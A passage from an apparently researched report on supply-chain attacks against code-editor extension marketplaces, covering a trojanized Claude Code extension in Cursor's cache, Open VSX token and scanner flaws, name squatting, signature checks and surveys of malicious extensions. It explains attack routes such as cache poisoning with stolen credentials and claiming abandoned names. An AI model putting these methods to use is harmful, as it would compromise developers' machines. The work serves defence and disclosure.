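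On 29 October, the attacker used that credential to put the altered copies of Claude Code directly into the cache. Cursor said the credential had been stolen from data exposed in its internal systems. The company might have prevented the attack by removing the credentials from the session records before sharing them and by keeping any credential that could change the cache out of the services its staff used every day.

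### Eleven hours in the marketplace

The altered copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, which covered much of the working day in Europe and the Americas. They carried version numbers 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 and affected Windows and macOS. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It collected details about the computer and tried to set up a lasting remote login for the attacker.

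Cursor said the login would fail on most machines because the code contained errors and lacked the administrator rights it needed. On those machines, the code still sent details of the computer to the attacker and installed files that kept running after the user removed the extension. According to Help Net Security, the macOS security firm Phorion warned that the login could work on a Mac where the user had already allowed remote access.

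In its first notice, Cursor wrote that at most 5,000 users "were affected". In the November update, it wrote that at most 5,000 users who had requested specific cached versions "potentially received" the malicious copy. The second wording is more careful, since requesting the file does not prove that the code ran. Cursor has not published how many machines ran it. Because Cursor based its limit on requests to its own cache, the figure is probably more reliable than the Open VSX download totals for GlassWorm, which bots had inflated.

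The exposure window was much longer than Nx Console's, which an automatic email from Microsoft's marketplace had helped to shorten. Anthropic could not have received such an email because nobody had uploaded a new version. Its own release records would have looked normal, and only Cursor could see that the cached copies had changed.

Cursor published its first notice the same day. It removed the altered copies, shut down the whole marketplace, replaced its keys, rebuilt the marketplace and put it back online. It also checked the other extensions and found no sign of tampering. The attacker's server went offline after Cursor contacted the company hosting it.

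According to Help Net Security, Cursor said it had reopened the marketplace "after confirming there is no further risk". But *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, in Network Security Magazine, reported that Cursor detected the intruder's last activity on 1 November. This suggests that Cursor had not yet fully shut the intruder out when it gave that assurance. The reports do not describe the activity, so it doesn't show that the marketplace was still open to attack.

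Cursor later stopped using Fireworks to run its models and cut off the company's access to shared data. It also redeployed its production systems as a precaution, according to Rojas (2026) in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*.

### Why the usual checks did not apply

The altered packages had the genuine identifier, anthropic.claude-code, and appeared under Anthropic's real publisher name. Open VSX scans uploaded packages, but nobody had uploaded these, so the scan did not cover them. An approval step or trusted publishing at Anthropic could not have stopped the attack for the same reason.

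Cursor's package screening probably did not help either, because a check on files as they arrive from Open VSX would miss a file that an intruder puts straight into the cache. Cursor could have found the swap by regularly comparing its cached packages with the originals, which were still available on Open VSX.

Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that there had been "no impersonation to spot" and that checking a publisher's name doesn't help when the publisher is real. The News International's *Malicious Claude Code extension hit Cursor* wrongly called the extension a counterfeit and advised readers to check its publisher and remove anything not from Anthropic. A reader who followed this advice would have seen Anthropic's name and kept the malicious copy.

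Sharma thought that monitoring software should detect within seconds when a coding extension adds remote-login keys. That seems reasonable, because an AI assistant reads files and runs commands all day but rarely needs to add such keys. But the software has to be running on the developer's machine, and someone has to act on the alert and tell Cursor before other users benefit.

An update delay might have helped, depending on how Cursor measures a version's age. The delay starts when a marketplace version is published. If an altered file replaced a version already listed, the editor could have treated it as old as the original. A one-day delay would then have protected a team only if the original was also less than a day old. Individual Cursor users can also set a delay if their team has not, as a staff member explained in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*.

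### The first reports and their corrections

Early reports disagreed about where the malicious version came from. On 30 October, OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported that somebody had published it on Open VSX and that the official extension was compromised. The article named an Anthropic employee as the owner of the Open VSX listing and raised the possibility that this person's account had been compromised, but acknowledged further down that it had not established where the analysed files came from. Phorion also reported that the malicious version was on Open VSX.

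Others disputed this the same day. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) examined registry records and the initial claims, and its headline placed the malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace. Sharma also disputed reports that the Open VSX version was compromised. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reported that Microsoft found no malicious copies on its own marketplace or on npm, and that Anthropic told Microsoft its systems had not been breached.

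Phorion corrected the marketplace name on 31 October and added version 2.1.312 to its report, according to Menow's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*. Two weeks later, Cursor's update confirmed that the attack had compromised neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's extension.

The mistake about Open VSX is understandable because the altered package had the same name and version number as the real one, so its label didn't show which server had delivered it. Researchers with a copy of the file could describe the malicious code accurately within hours, but they needed registry records or Cursor's internal logs to learn how the file had reached users.

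That mistake could have sent users of Windsurf and other editors looking for a problem they did not have. Cursor's own early omission was potentially more harmful, because its *Security notice* of 29 October named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. A user with the altered 2.1.312 could have concluded from it that their machine was safe. Cursor had promised to contact affected users directly, which may have limited the harm, and by 5 November the notice's title named both versions.

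First-day reports are therefore a good reason to stop using a suspect version immediately, but a poor basis for deciding who was at fault or which other versions are safe. Early reports about Amazon Q and Nx Console also contained errors that later evidence corrected.

### Whether a signature check would have caught the swap

A package signature should reveal any change made after signing, so in principle it could have exposed the altered copies. Cursor has not explained how its editor used signatures in October 2026, so it is unclear whether one would have done so in practice.

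The registry's side of signing is fairly well documented. Pkg Stats' *node-ovsx-sign* describes an open-source tool for signing and verifying VS Code extensions that records the size and SHA-256 value of every file in a package. The SHA-256 value is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Signing also requires a private key that stays on the registry's server. OpenSourceMalware found that the attacker had changed only one file, the extension's main program, but this would have been enough to make its fingerprint differ from the signed one.

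The attacker might also have been able to replace the signature, because Cursor's marketplace server supplies both packages and signature files. Steve_Han found this when a corrupt signature file blocked the installation of a popular extension (*Ms-toolsai.jupyter extension fails to install via CLI/UI*). But the attacker could not have made a valid new signature without the registry's private key, and nobody has reported that key stolen.

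For the signature check to work, the editor must refuse a package whose signature is missing or wrong, and it must get the public key from somewhere the attacker cannot change. If Cursor signed packages itself instead of relying on Open VSX's signatures, the protection would depend on whether the attacker could also use Cursor's signing system.

Cursor's statements about verification are inconsistent. In February 2026, users of Cursor 2.5 reported in *Extensions Fail to Install in Dev Containers* that they could not install certain extensions because the editor's server program lacked the node-ovsx-sign tool. A single failed check also removed extensions that had installed correctly. A staff member replied that signature verification was new and that they had thought it was still off. Cursor fixed the problem soon afterwards.

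According to Cursor's security page in April, the editor still did not verify the signatures of marketplace extensions. Verification was off by default, whereas VS Code has it on. Anyone who turned it on in Cursor would see a message at every download that verification had failed. Cursor planned to add proper support in the medium term. The page may have been out of date, or Cursor may have turned verification off again after the trouble in February.

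Enterprise teams that had turned on Cursor's optional signature requirement should have been protected if the check worked as described, but none has reported that it blocked the altered copies.

For everyone else, the signature check was probably off or did not block installation. In its first notice, Cursor explained why the remote login would usually fail, but did not suggest that the check had stopped anyone from installing the extension. The omission is weak evidence, since a company might leave out such a detail on the first day.

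A compulsory check would stop users from installing extensions whenever the editor was unable to verify their signatures. The person who reported the February problem suggested that the editor should install them anyway in that case. This would have spared users a frustrating failure, but an attacker who controlled the cache could then have defeated the check by deleting or damaging the signature file.

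## What researchers found when they tested the registries

Most of the weaknesses described so far were discovered because attackers used them. Security researchers found others by trying harmless versions of an attack on a registry or an editor and reporting what worked. These tests can show that a gap exists, but finding out whether anyone else had found it, or how often they used it, requires upload records or a search of published extensions. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so their descriptions of a flaw are more reliable than their estimates of the damage it could have done.

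### A nightly job with a key to every extension

The most serious flaw was in a job that Open VSX ran every night. Publishers can upload an extension directly or propose adding it to a public list, whose extensions Open VSX builds and publishes itself. As Koi's *Marketplace Takeover* explains, the job copied the source code of each extension on the list and checked whether its version number had gone up. If so, it installed the libraries the extension needed, built it and published the result. It did this with the token of Open VSX's service account, which could release a new version of any extension in the registry.

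Installing a JavaScript project's libraries can run scripts bundled with them. The job ran these scripts where they could read the token, so any listed extension, or any library it used, could have copied it. Koi confirmed this with an example repository. AWS had made a similar mistake with Amazon Q, but the Open VSX token was far more valuable because it worked for every publisher.

Koi wrote that someone who stole the token could have overwritten existing extensions. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* disputes this, saying the token could publish new versions under any name but could not delete or overwrite published ones. The distinction matters little to users, because their editors install new versions automatically. It makes an investigation easier, though, because an attacker could not have altered older versions unnoticed.

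The foundation also stressed that an attacker would have needed to take over an extension on the list, or get a new one past a manual review and add the harmful code later. These requirements rule out many attackers, but the foundation's account omits the libraries, which the registry's reviewers did not control.

Koi reported the flaw on 4 May 2025, and the registry's developers proposed a first fix the next day. Their sixth attempt, deployed on 24 June, isolated each build from the credentials. The foundation replaced the token only then, so anyone who had copied it in early May could have used it for another seven weeks. Neither account mentions suspending the nightly job in the meantime, which would have closed the gap but delayed updates.

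The foundation then looked for signs that someone had used the token. Everything published with it appeared under the service account's name, so the foundation could compare those uploads with the current and past lists. It found 20 versions of 14 extensions that had no clear link to the lists, which registry staff had probably published by hand. Another 61 versions, from 51 other extensions, had some irregularity, such as no matching release in the source repository. The foundation reviewed all 81 versions manually and found no sign of compromise, but deactivated them while it contacted their makers.

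This is fairly good evidence that nobody published with the token. It can't show whether somebody copied the token and never used it, but replacing the token made any copy useless.

Beyond the fix, the foundation recommended that the registry's operators adopt a documented vetting process for additions to the list and regularly review extensions already on it, especially after updates. It also recommended replacing the shared token with separate credentials for each publisher name, so that a single theft could not affect the whole registry. It suggested that the operators consider ending automatic publishing, or at least remove the manual shortcut that had made the 20 unexplained versions hard to trace.

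### Two later flaws in the registry's software

In February 2026, Koi found a flaw in Open VSX's new scanner that could let extensions pass without being scanned. Uploading many extensions at once could use up the database connections needed to start the scans, so that none ran. The software then returned the same value as when an administrator had chosen not to set up any scanners, so the registry marked the extension as passed. A recovery program meant to restart failed scans contained the same mistake.

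Koi could trigger the flaw reliably under controlled conditions. On the live registry the timing would have been tight, but Open VSX didn't limit how often someone could publish, so an attacker could have kept trying. The foundation fixed the flaw within three days, before it planned to start blocking uploads, so the flaw probably let through little that the scanner would otherwise have stopped. If the flaw had still been there when enforcement began, users could not have told an unscanned extension from a scanned one.

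Another researcher found a way to obtain a publisher's token through the registry's website. *Stored XSS on Open VSX Registry Leading to Publisher Account Takeover*, a report on the Eclipse Foundation's issue tracker, explains that anyone with a free account could upload an extension containing a web page, which the site would display as if it were part of Open VSX. If a logged-in publisher followed a link to that page, a script in it could create a publishing token in the publisher's name. The researcher tested a version of the attack that kept all data inside the browser, then removed the extension.

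The researcher emailed the registry's security address on 21 May 2026 and had received no reply when they filed the report. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-13323* (2026), a vulnerability record from 1 July, lists version 1.0.2 of the registry software as the first without the flaw. It rates the severity at 4.1 out of 10. The researcher rated it 8.8, taking into account what a malicious update could later do on users' machines, which may explain much of the difference. The flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

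### Names that nobody had claimed

Koi's placeholder extensions tested a weakness that involved both the registry and the editors. VS Code recommends extensions when a user opens certain file types or has certain programs installed. The forks inherited VS Code's recommendations, some of which were for extensions that Open VSX did not have.

Koi registered six of the missing names. One was for a PostgreSQL extension that the editors suggested to anyone who had PostgreSQL on their computer. Koi's placeholder had no icon and its description made clear what it was, but it was installed over 500 times, about half the total for all six. Some of these installations may have been automated downloads by mirrors or security scanners, so fewer people may have clicked "install". The result is still strong evidence that developers trust their editor's recommendations, since nothing on the placeholder's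 page would have made them want it.

| Organization | Koi's report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for Antigravity | 23 November 2025 | Closed the report twice on 25 November, accepted it the next day, removed 13 recommendations on 26 December and marked it fixed on 1 January 2026 |
| Cursor | 24 November | Fixed the problem by 1 December |
| Windsurf | 24 November | Did not reply to Koi |
| Eclipse Foundation | 26 November | Checked the remaining names on the editors' lists and removed unofficial contributors from them |

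Google first said the problem was infeasible to fix. It accepted the report only after Koi had explained twice that an attacker could use a new account instead of compromising an existing one.

The Hacker News reported that Windsurf had released a fix too. Koi's account is first-hand, but Windsurf could have changed its list of recommended extensions without answering Koi. The foundation's work protected Windsurf's users whether or not there was a fix, because an extension name held by a trusted owner is safe even if an editor still recommends it.

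That work covered only the names on the recommendation lists, and many more extensions exist only in Microsoft's store. In July 2026, Pluto Security, which sells protection for workplace computers, showed how an extension published under one of those names could reach a developer who wasn't looking for anything new. Several forks offer to import a new user's VS Code extensions with one click. Pluto found that the forks read the extensions' identifiers and download whatever Open VSX has under the same names, rather than copying the files already on the computer.

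Pluto chose View Node Package, an extension with over 115,000 installations on Microsoft's marketplace. Its maker had never published it on Open VSX. Pluto registered the name there and uploaded a stand-in that did nothing except signal that it was installed. When Pluto imported the real extension from VS Code into Cursor, the editor installed the stand-in without a warning. Pluto then published a newer version of the stand-in and repeated the import on a clean machine, and Cursor fetched the update.

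The stand-in was downloaded 288 times in six days. Pluto described these downloads as 288 copies on developers' machines, but some may have been automated, as with Koi's placeholders. The import test is better evidence because Pluto watched the substitution happen.

When someone installed an extension by hand, Cursor, Windsurf and Amazon's Kiro all asked whether the user trusted the publisher. Kiro also asked when importing extensions, while Cursor and Windsurf imported them without asking. The prompt showed the familiar publisher name, not the account that had uploaded the file. Open VSX's website named that account in its banner for unverified publishers, but most people install extensions from inside the editor and never see it.

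Pluto reported the problem to Open VSX, which removed 150 imitations that Pluto had found from other accounts. It also reported the problem to the makers of the editors and was still waiting for their answers when it published. It wanted the editors to warn users before an import, show the registry's banner themselves, and turn off automatic updates for extensions from unverified publishers. Turning off automatic updates would help most against an attacker who publishes a harmless copy first and adds malicious code later.

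### Names that publishers had given up

Microsoft's marketplace let people reuse extension names that were no longer in use. In June 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found a malicious extension called shiba, the same name as one it had reported in March. Microsoft's documentation requires every extension name to be unique, so ReversingLabs investigated how someone had reused it.

ReversingLabs published a simple test extension, then tried to publish another with the same name, first from the same publisher account and then from a new one. The marketplace refused both attempts. It also refused after ReversingLabs unpublished the original (unpublishing hides an extension but keeps its statistics). When ReversingLabs removed the original completely, the marketplace accepted the name from either account. It also accepted a name that an earlier malicious extension had used.

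The Hacker News (2025) covered the finding in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious VS Code Extensions Exploit Name Reuse Loophole* reported that there was no public sign at the time that Microsoft had acted on it.

ReversingLabs correctly warned that anyone could reuse the name of any popular extension once its maker removed it. The new extension could deceive people who searched for the old name. It would not reach the original's users as an update, however, because an extension from a different publisher has a different identifier.

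The security company Bloom found a more direct route through extension packs, which install several extensions together, according to a company announcement carried by Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A pack lists its members by identifier, and some packs listed extensions that were missing from the marketplace because their makers had deleted them or never published them there. Bloom found missing extensions in 94 of 321 packs on Open VSX and 677 of 4,179 on Microsoft's marketplace. The affected packs had over 500,000 downloads in total.

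If an extension pack listed a missing extension, anyone who could recreate that extension under its full identifier would have it installed along with the pack. Bloom tried this on Open VSX with a missing extension called prettify-json. The registry rejected the first upload because its index still contained a reference to the name, but accepted the extension when Bloom raised the version number. People who had installed a pack long before could also have received the new extension through an update.

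In most of the affected packs on Microsoft's marketplace, the missing extension belonged to a publisher name that was already taken. Only 60 packs pointed to an unregistered publisher name that an outsider could have claimed, so the download total overstates how many people an attacker could easily have reached.

Bloom reported the problem to Open VSX on 5 February 2026 and to Microsoft on 17 February. The Eclipse Foundation took over the names at risk and began rejecting packs that refer to nonexistent extensions. Microsoft first rated the problem as moderate, then reopened the case when Bloom sent more evidence. It later told Bloom that it had added protections in October 2025 for removals by its own administrators and in June 2026 for removals by publishers.

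So the rule that ReversingLabs tested has changed, although the date is uncertain. In *Urgent Help Needed*, posted on Microsoft's help forum on 1 April, Song (2026) asked for help after clicking "Remove" instead of "Unpublish" by mistake. The marketplace would not let Song reuse the extension's name. This was two months before the change that Microsoft described to Bloom, so Microsoft may have introduced the rule gradually. A contractor on the forum replied that only the Marketplace's support team could release a deleted name. This inconveniences honest publishers, but it is a much smaller problem than letting strangers take the names.

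### Uploading a harmless sample

A few days after the GitHub breach, MDSec, a British company that simulates attacks for its clients, tested the scans on Microsoft's marketplace by uploading something that behaved like malware to see whether it would get through. MDSec's *Visual Studio Extensions Revisited* (2026) describes the test, which used the marketplace's Visual Studio section, not the one for VS Code.

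MDSec opened a throwaway account and tried to register "Microsoft" as its publisher name. The marketplace refused, but it accepted "MSAzure", which resembles the name of Microsoft's cloud service. MDSec then uploaded an extension that formatted data files but could also download and run a program. Microsoft ran some checks and allowed the extension to be published.

Like the malicious Nx Console version, this extension fetched the rest of its code later, which static scans are bad at detecting. MDSec's analysis of the marketplace, which combined pattern searches with an AI model, later identified the test extension. But the pattern searches flagged 1,153 extensions for closer inspection, so a marketplace that held every such package for review would delay many harmless releases.

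This was a single sample, so it shows that such an extension can pass, but not how often Microsoft's scans fail. MDSec suspected that the checks had nothing to do with security, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is true. The result may not apply to VS Code extensions, because Microsoft says its sandbox test covers VS Code packages. None of these researchers tested the many varied samples needed to measure a failure rate.

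In November 2025, an extension that openly behaved like ransomware appeared on the VS Code marketplace. According to TechRadar, the news site BleepingComputer thought the uploader might have been testing Microsoft's review before a better-hidden attack. The uploader's motive is unknown, but this case reflects worse on the scans than MDSec's test did, because the code was not disguised.

OX Security, another security vendor, tested extensions installed from outside the marketplace. In May and June 2025, its researchers copied the identifying details of verified extensions into their own packages, which opened the computer's calculator to prove that they could run commands. OX Security's *Can You Trust That Verified Symbol* reports that VS Code, Visual Studio, IntelliJ IDEA and Cursor all showed the verified badge on the altered extensions when they were installed from a file. VS Code, for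 example, checked the copied identifier with the marketplace, which correctly reported that the extension with that identifier was verified.

Microsoft said this behaviour was by design, because an attacker could not publish such a package on the Marketplace, and that signature verification would block the altered files. OX Security found that the method still worked on 29 June. JetBrains replied that its editor warns users who install a plugin from a file. These answers are reasonable as long as altered packages can come only from outside the marketplace.

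Cursor replied that it did not verify extension signatures, and that VS Code checked them only at installation. OX Security advised editor makers to accept only marketplace-signed extensions and to check the fingerprint of every file in them. The altered copies of Claude Code appeared in Cursor's own marketplace more than a year later.

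## What surveys of published extensions have found

Researchers estimate how much harmful code the marketplaces carry by downloading and scanning thousands of published extensions. Two such surveys of Microsoft's marketplace, about a year apart, reported 26 and almost 1,300 malicious extensions. Most of the difference probably comes from how each survey defined "malicious".

### The 2024 study and its 5.6%

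Edirimannage and colleagues collected their 52,880 extensions between July and October 2023. Microsoft has tightened several of its checks since then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers first examined every extension without running it. They submitted each one to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and used Retire.js to find bundled libraries with publicly known vulnerabilities. They also searched the code for risky uses of the editor's functions. They then ran 2,698 extensions, chosen mostly because they contacted the network, in a modified copy of VS Code that recorded what each extension did and what it sent.

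The study labelled 2,969 extensions, or 5.6%, as suspicious:

| Reason for the label | Extensions |
|---|---|
| Contains a library with a known vulnerability | 2,620 |
| Sends source code over the internet | 108 |
| Weakens the computer's security | 69 |
| Tracks users | 49 |
| Misuses the marketplace, for example with copies or test uploads | 42 |
| At least four antivirus engines flagged it | 26 |
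| Hides some of its activity | 18 |
| Sends other data | 15 |
| Reads private keys or cloud credentials | 14 |
| Contacts an address that at least four engines flagged | 8 |

These rows add up to exactly 2,969, so either no extension had two problems or the study counted some extensions twice.

Almost nine in ten of the suspicious extensions were flagged because of a vulnerable library. That usually means the developer hasn't updated the library, which is careless but not malicious. The researchers showed that a malicious extension could exploit 19 of the most serious vulnerabilities through other extensions on the same machine. But it would gain little by doing this, because it already has all the user's permissions.

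Sending source code over the internet is also weak evidence of malice. Of the 108 extensions that did so, 78 sent it to language models, which an AI assistant has to do unless its model runs locally. The researchers' criticism of 27 extensions was better founded, because their marketplace pages gave little information about who received the code.

The study defined files as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged them, and 26 extensions, about one in 2,000, met that definition. A threshold of one engine would have raised the number to 835. Those 835 extensions had 122 million installations between them, but the 163 that at least two engines flagged had only 1.8 million. Nearly all the installations therefore belonged to extensions that just one engine flagged, and many of these flags were probably false alarms about popular products. The figure of 26 could still be too low, because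 antivirus engines often miss malware written for a single attack.

### Later surveys

Most later surveys asked narrower questions. According to *Protect Your Secrets* (2024), 2,325 of 27,261 extensions handled credentials in ways that could expose them. The researchers downloaded 48,692 extensions in September 2023 and dropped those with no source code or fewer than ten installations. They traced how data moved through the code of the rest and trained a text classifier on 500 manually examined extensions. Some of the affected extensions were AI coding assistants, which often store a key for a model provider. These are security weaknesses, like the one LayerX reported in Cursor, and are not evidence that the makers stole anything.

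The figure of almost 1,300 comes from a 2024 scan with a tool called ExtensionTotal. Tech Newsday's *Malicious code in millions of installs traced to Microsoft Visual Studio* reports that the tool found 1,283 extensions with known malicious code, 8,161 that communicated with fixed internet addresses and 1,452 that ran unknown programs. The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft, but many of the extensions stayed on the marketplace. The first count is nearly fifty times the 26 from the academic study, and the marketplace is unlikely to have got that much worse in a year. The other two counts describe behaviour that is often legitimate, since an assistant may well start a helper program or contact a fixed address.

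ReversingLabs counted 105 detections of malicious software among VS Code extensions in the first ten months of 2025, up from 27 in all of 2024. Attackers were probably more active, but the company may also have been searching more thoroughly, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

In December 2025, the same company found 19 malicious extensions from a campaign that had been active since February. Most of them contained a doctored copy of a popular JavaScript library. The official version on npm was harmless, so anyone who checked only the names of the bundled libraries would have found nothing wrong.

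*Software Dark Matter* (2026) scanned about 3,000 of the most downloaded extensions on Open VSX and compared the files in each with the libraries its manifest declared. Extensions often include third-party code that the manifest doesn't list. Security tools that read only the manifest miss this code, which makes it harder to find every affected extension when someone discovers a flaw in a library.

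### The secrets that Wiz found

In early 2025, while looking for malicious extensions, Wiz found that publishers had left more than 550 working secrets in over 500 extensions on the two registries. The secrets were of 67 types, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini, cloud logins and database passwords. Wiz validated each secret before counting it, so this is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious code patterns.

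More than 100 of the secrets were publishing tokens for Microsoft's marketplace, and more than 30 were for Open VSX. Anyone who found them could have sent malicious updates to extensions with about 150,000 installations in total. Many of those installations were colour themes, which users tend to regard as safe because a theme needs no code of its own. One token would have let an attacker target the staff of a large Chinese company through an extension made for them.

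Secrets usually leaked because the publisher had included a hidden settings file in the extension by mistake. Over the year, Wiz saw more secrets leak through the configuration files of AI tools.

Wiz also found many Microsoft tokens that had leaked in 2023 and since expired. In several cases, an Open VSX token had leaked in the same place and still worked. This is good evidence that Open VSX was right to promise shorter token lifetimes after GlassWorm.

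Microsoft at first treated the leaks as a series of individual mistakes. Wiz reported them on 30 March 2025, and Microsoft notified the affected publishers and closed the case on 1 May. Wiz objected that publicity could do harm if nothing stopped new leaks, and Microsoft reopened the case on 13 May. By 12 August it had announced its secret scanner for the Marketplace. Wiz pointed out the same day that the scanner did not detect the Marketplace's own publishing tokens.

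### What Microsoft removes

The 110 removals that Microsoft reported for the first months of 2025 came from 136 reviews, so about four in five reviews ended in removal. Users' reports prompted many of the reviews, so this share does not measure how accurate Microsoft's scanners are. It also excludes uploads that the first scan blocked. Microsoft's 110 removals in under six months exceed ReversingLabs's 105 detections in ten months, so a security company's count can leave out much of what Microsoft finds.

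Microsoft keeps a public list of later removals called RemovedPackages. In *VSMEx*, Zhauniarovich and Alachkar use this list and Microsoft's list of malicious extensions to build a research collection, saving copies of the packages before they disappear from the marketplace. They share the copies only with researchers who write from an institutional address, because the malware still works.

Microsoft's list can also add to what security companies report. In December 2025, Microsoft removed Codo AI, a working AI tool that contained malicious code, and another extension from the same publisher. Briefly's *Researchers Find Malicious VS Code, Go, npm, and Rust Packages*, a repost of an article from The Hacker News, adds that the list included a third malicious package from that publisher. Microsoft may have checked the publisher's other extensions after the first removal.

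### Why most alarms can be false

Microsoft could remove more extensions if it acted on everything a scanner flagged, but most of those extensions might be harmless because malicious uploads are rare. The following illustration uses invented rates.

Suppose publishers upload 100,000 packages and 100 of them are malicious. A scanner catches 95% of the malicious packages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

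- **Real alarms:** 95% of 100 is 95, so the scanner misses five malicious packages.
- **False alarms:** 1% of the 99,900 harmless packages is 999.
- **All alarms:** 95 + 999 = 1,094, of which about 9% are real.

A reviewer would have to look at more than ten harmless packages for every malicious one. A scanner that caught all 100 malicious packages would barely change this ratio. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, because only about 100 false alarms would remain and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

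AI assistants may well cause more than their share of false alarms, because much of their normal behaviour looks suspicious. Mistakes also affect honest publishers. One example is Microsoft's disputed removal of Material Theme, a colour theme with nearly 4 million installations. The VS Code team cited "heavily obfuscated code", according to SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed*.

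### Assistants that spied on their users

The most widely installed malicious AI extensions in these scans were two working assistants on Microsoft's marketplace. Koi Security's *MaliciousCorgi* reports that both answered programming questions and completed code as advertised. For code completion, they sent the model about 20 lines around the user's cursor, which is normal. They also sent the full contents of every file the user opened to a server in China, and sent them again after each edit. That server could request up to 50 more files from the project at any time. A hidden page inside each extension loaded four analytics services to build a profile of the user.

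Koi Security used its own scanner to find two AI coding assistants that contained spying code. The Hacker News listed 1,340,869 installations for one and 151,751 for the other, and both were still available when it reported on them. Neither was a compromised version. The publishers themselves had included the spying code, so contribution rules, release approval and package signatures would have made no difference. Sending some code is part of an assistant's job, so a malware scan would have had to recognize that these extensions sent too much.

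A cruder attack used the name of Moltbot, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and that had suddenly become popular. Moltbot had no VS Code extension, and on 27 January 2026 somebody published a fake one. According to The Hacker News (2026), it installed a genuine remote-desktop program that gave the attacker access to the machine whenever the user opened the editor. The security vendor Aikido flagged the extension, and Microsoft removed it. Name protection is weak against this kind of attack because the marketplace has no real extension to compare the fake with.

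Microsoft also needed outside help to find a malicious extension that appeared on its marketplace in November 2025. TechRadar's *Malicious AI-made extension with ransomware capabilities* credits the discovery to John Tuckner of the security company Secure Annex. The extension's description stated that it would upload and encrypt the user's files. Tuckner reported it to Microsoft, which at first ignored the report.

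### Copies and counterfeits on Open VSX

In the summer of 2026, outsiders found three large batches of imitation extensions on Open VSX. In the first, which Pluto Security (2026) named Count Dooku, throwaway accounts published 58 versions of copied extensions between 26 and 30 June, many with names linked to AI products such as Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Cline. In 43 of them, Pluto found added code that gave each computer a lasting identifier and sent it to the operator's server. The code did not appear to steal files or passwords. The other 15 fitted the same pattern but lacked the tracking code.

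Pluto Security then searched Open VSX for popular extensions from Microsoft's marketplace that someone other than the owner had republished, and found 150, again from throwaway accounts. More than a dozen had names referring to AI products. None carried malicious code, but the publisher had changed many of them to run every time the editor started, whereas the originals ran only on request. Pluto concluded that the operator planned to add malicious code later through an update. That is a reasonable suspicion, though nobody can prove what an update would have contained.

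Ten of the 15 Count Dooku versions without tracking code also appear by name among the 150, so adding the two totals would count those extensions twice.

The 77 counterfeit extensions that Manifold Security found borrowed the names of organizations such as AMD, LEGO Education and a US federal agency, and all sent data to one newly registered web address. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026) notes that 58 of them sent little more than the computer's name. The other 19 also collected the user's login name and project details, which on a build server could include the full name of a private repository.

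According to Infosecurity Magazine, the marketplace pages of those 19 counterfeits had a "Telemetry" section that listed nearly all the data they collected. This disclosure made them look respectable, but Manifold checked it against the code and found one false statement, about the build-server data, which was the most sensitive item.

| Extensions | Marketplace | How outsiders found them | What happened to them |
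|---|---|---|---|
| Two spying assistants | Microsoft | Koi Security's scanner flagged them | Still available when reported |
| Fake Moltbot assistant | Microsoft | Aikido analysed it | Microsoft removed it |
| Count Dooku copies | Open VSX | Pluto Security matched accounts, dates and added code | Registry removed many; 16 versions remained on 30 June |
| 150 squatted names | Open VSX | Pluto Security compared owners on the two marketplaces | Registry removed them after the report |
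| 77 counterfeits | Open VSX | Manifold Security traced them to one web address | Registry removed them by 3 August, a day before Manifold published |

According to the published accounts, an outside company made the discovery in each of these cases. This may make the marketplaces look worse than they are, because security companies publicize what they find, while few people hear about uploads that a marketplace blocked. Still, all of these extensions got past whatever checks were in place, even though many of the copies on Open VSX carried its banner for unverified publishers.

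### Why installation counts mislead

Reports of malicious extensions usually lead with the number of installations, which rarely equals the number of victims. Koi Security wrote that 1.5 million developers had trusted the two spying assistants, but it counted each installation as a different person. Someone who installed an assistant on two computers, or tried both, would count twice.

Attackers can also inflate download counts. One of the 150 copies on Open VSX, an imitation of an extension called Wolf, showed 1.5 million downloads 16 days after it appeared. The real Wolf had taken years to reach 962,000 installations on Microsoft's marketplace. Pluto Security concluded that the operator had faked the downloads to make the copy look popular. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) made a similar point about the 35,800 downloads attributed to GlassWorm.

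Download counts are hard to interpret even when no one has inflated them. A script that sets up a fresh cloud computer for each task may download the same extension every time. If a registry counts updates as downloads, one user can appear many times. If it leaves them out, as Microsoft may have done with Nx Console, the count can miss most of the people who received a malicious version. The operator of the 77 counterfeits seems to have had the same difficulty, because the code reported whether a project's settings had installed the extension automatically.

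Adding up installations across many extensions gives a worse measure of how many developers are affected, because a developer with ten of the extensions is counted ten times. Edirimannage and colleagues give their suspicious extensions a total of 61 million installations in one place and 613 million in another, and their conclusion refers to over 500 million developers at risk. Pluto's figure of 46 million installations for the 150 squatted names is also easy to misread, because it refers to the genuine extensions on Microsoft's marketplace and not to the copies.

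One very popular extension can skew an average installation count. The extensions in *Protect Your Secrets* averaged 70,000 installations, but one of them, Python, had almost 100 million. By contrast, Edirimannage and colleagues found 60 extensions that switched off a check on encrypted connections, and half of those had fewer than about 315 installations.

An extension with few installations can also be unsafe. Codo AI had only 25 installations when Microsoft removed it, and the company extension whose token Wiz found was dangerous because its few users all worked for the same large employer.

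## How a compromised version is withdrawn, replaced and cleaned up

No single party can withdraw a compromised version, replace it and clean up after it. The publisher controls the extension's versions, the marketplace controls its listing, and the editor's maker decides which extensions the editor blocks or deletes. Only users or their employers can clean the affected computers.

| Step | Who can take it | What remains |
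|---|---|---|
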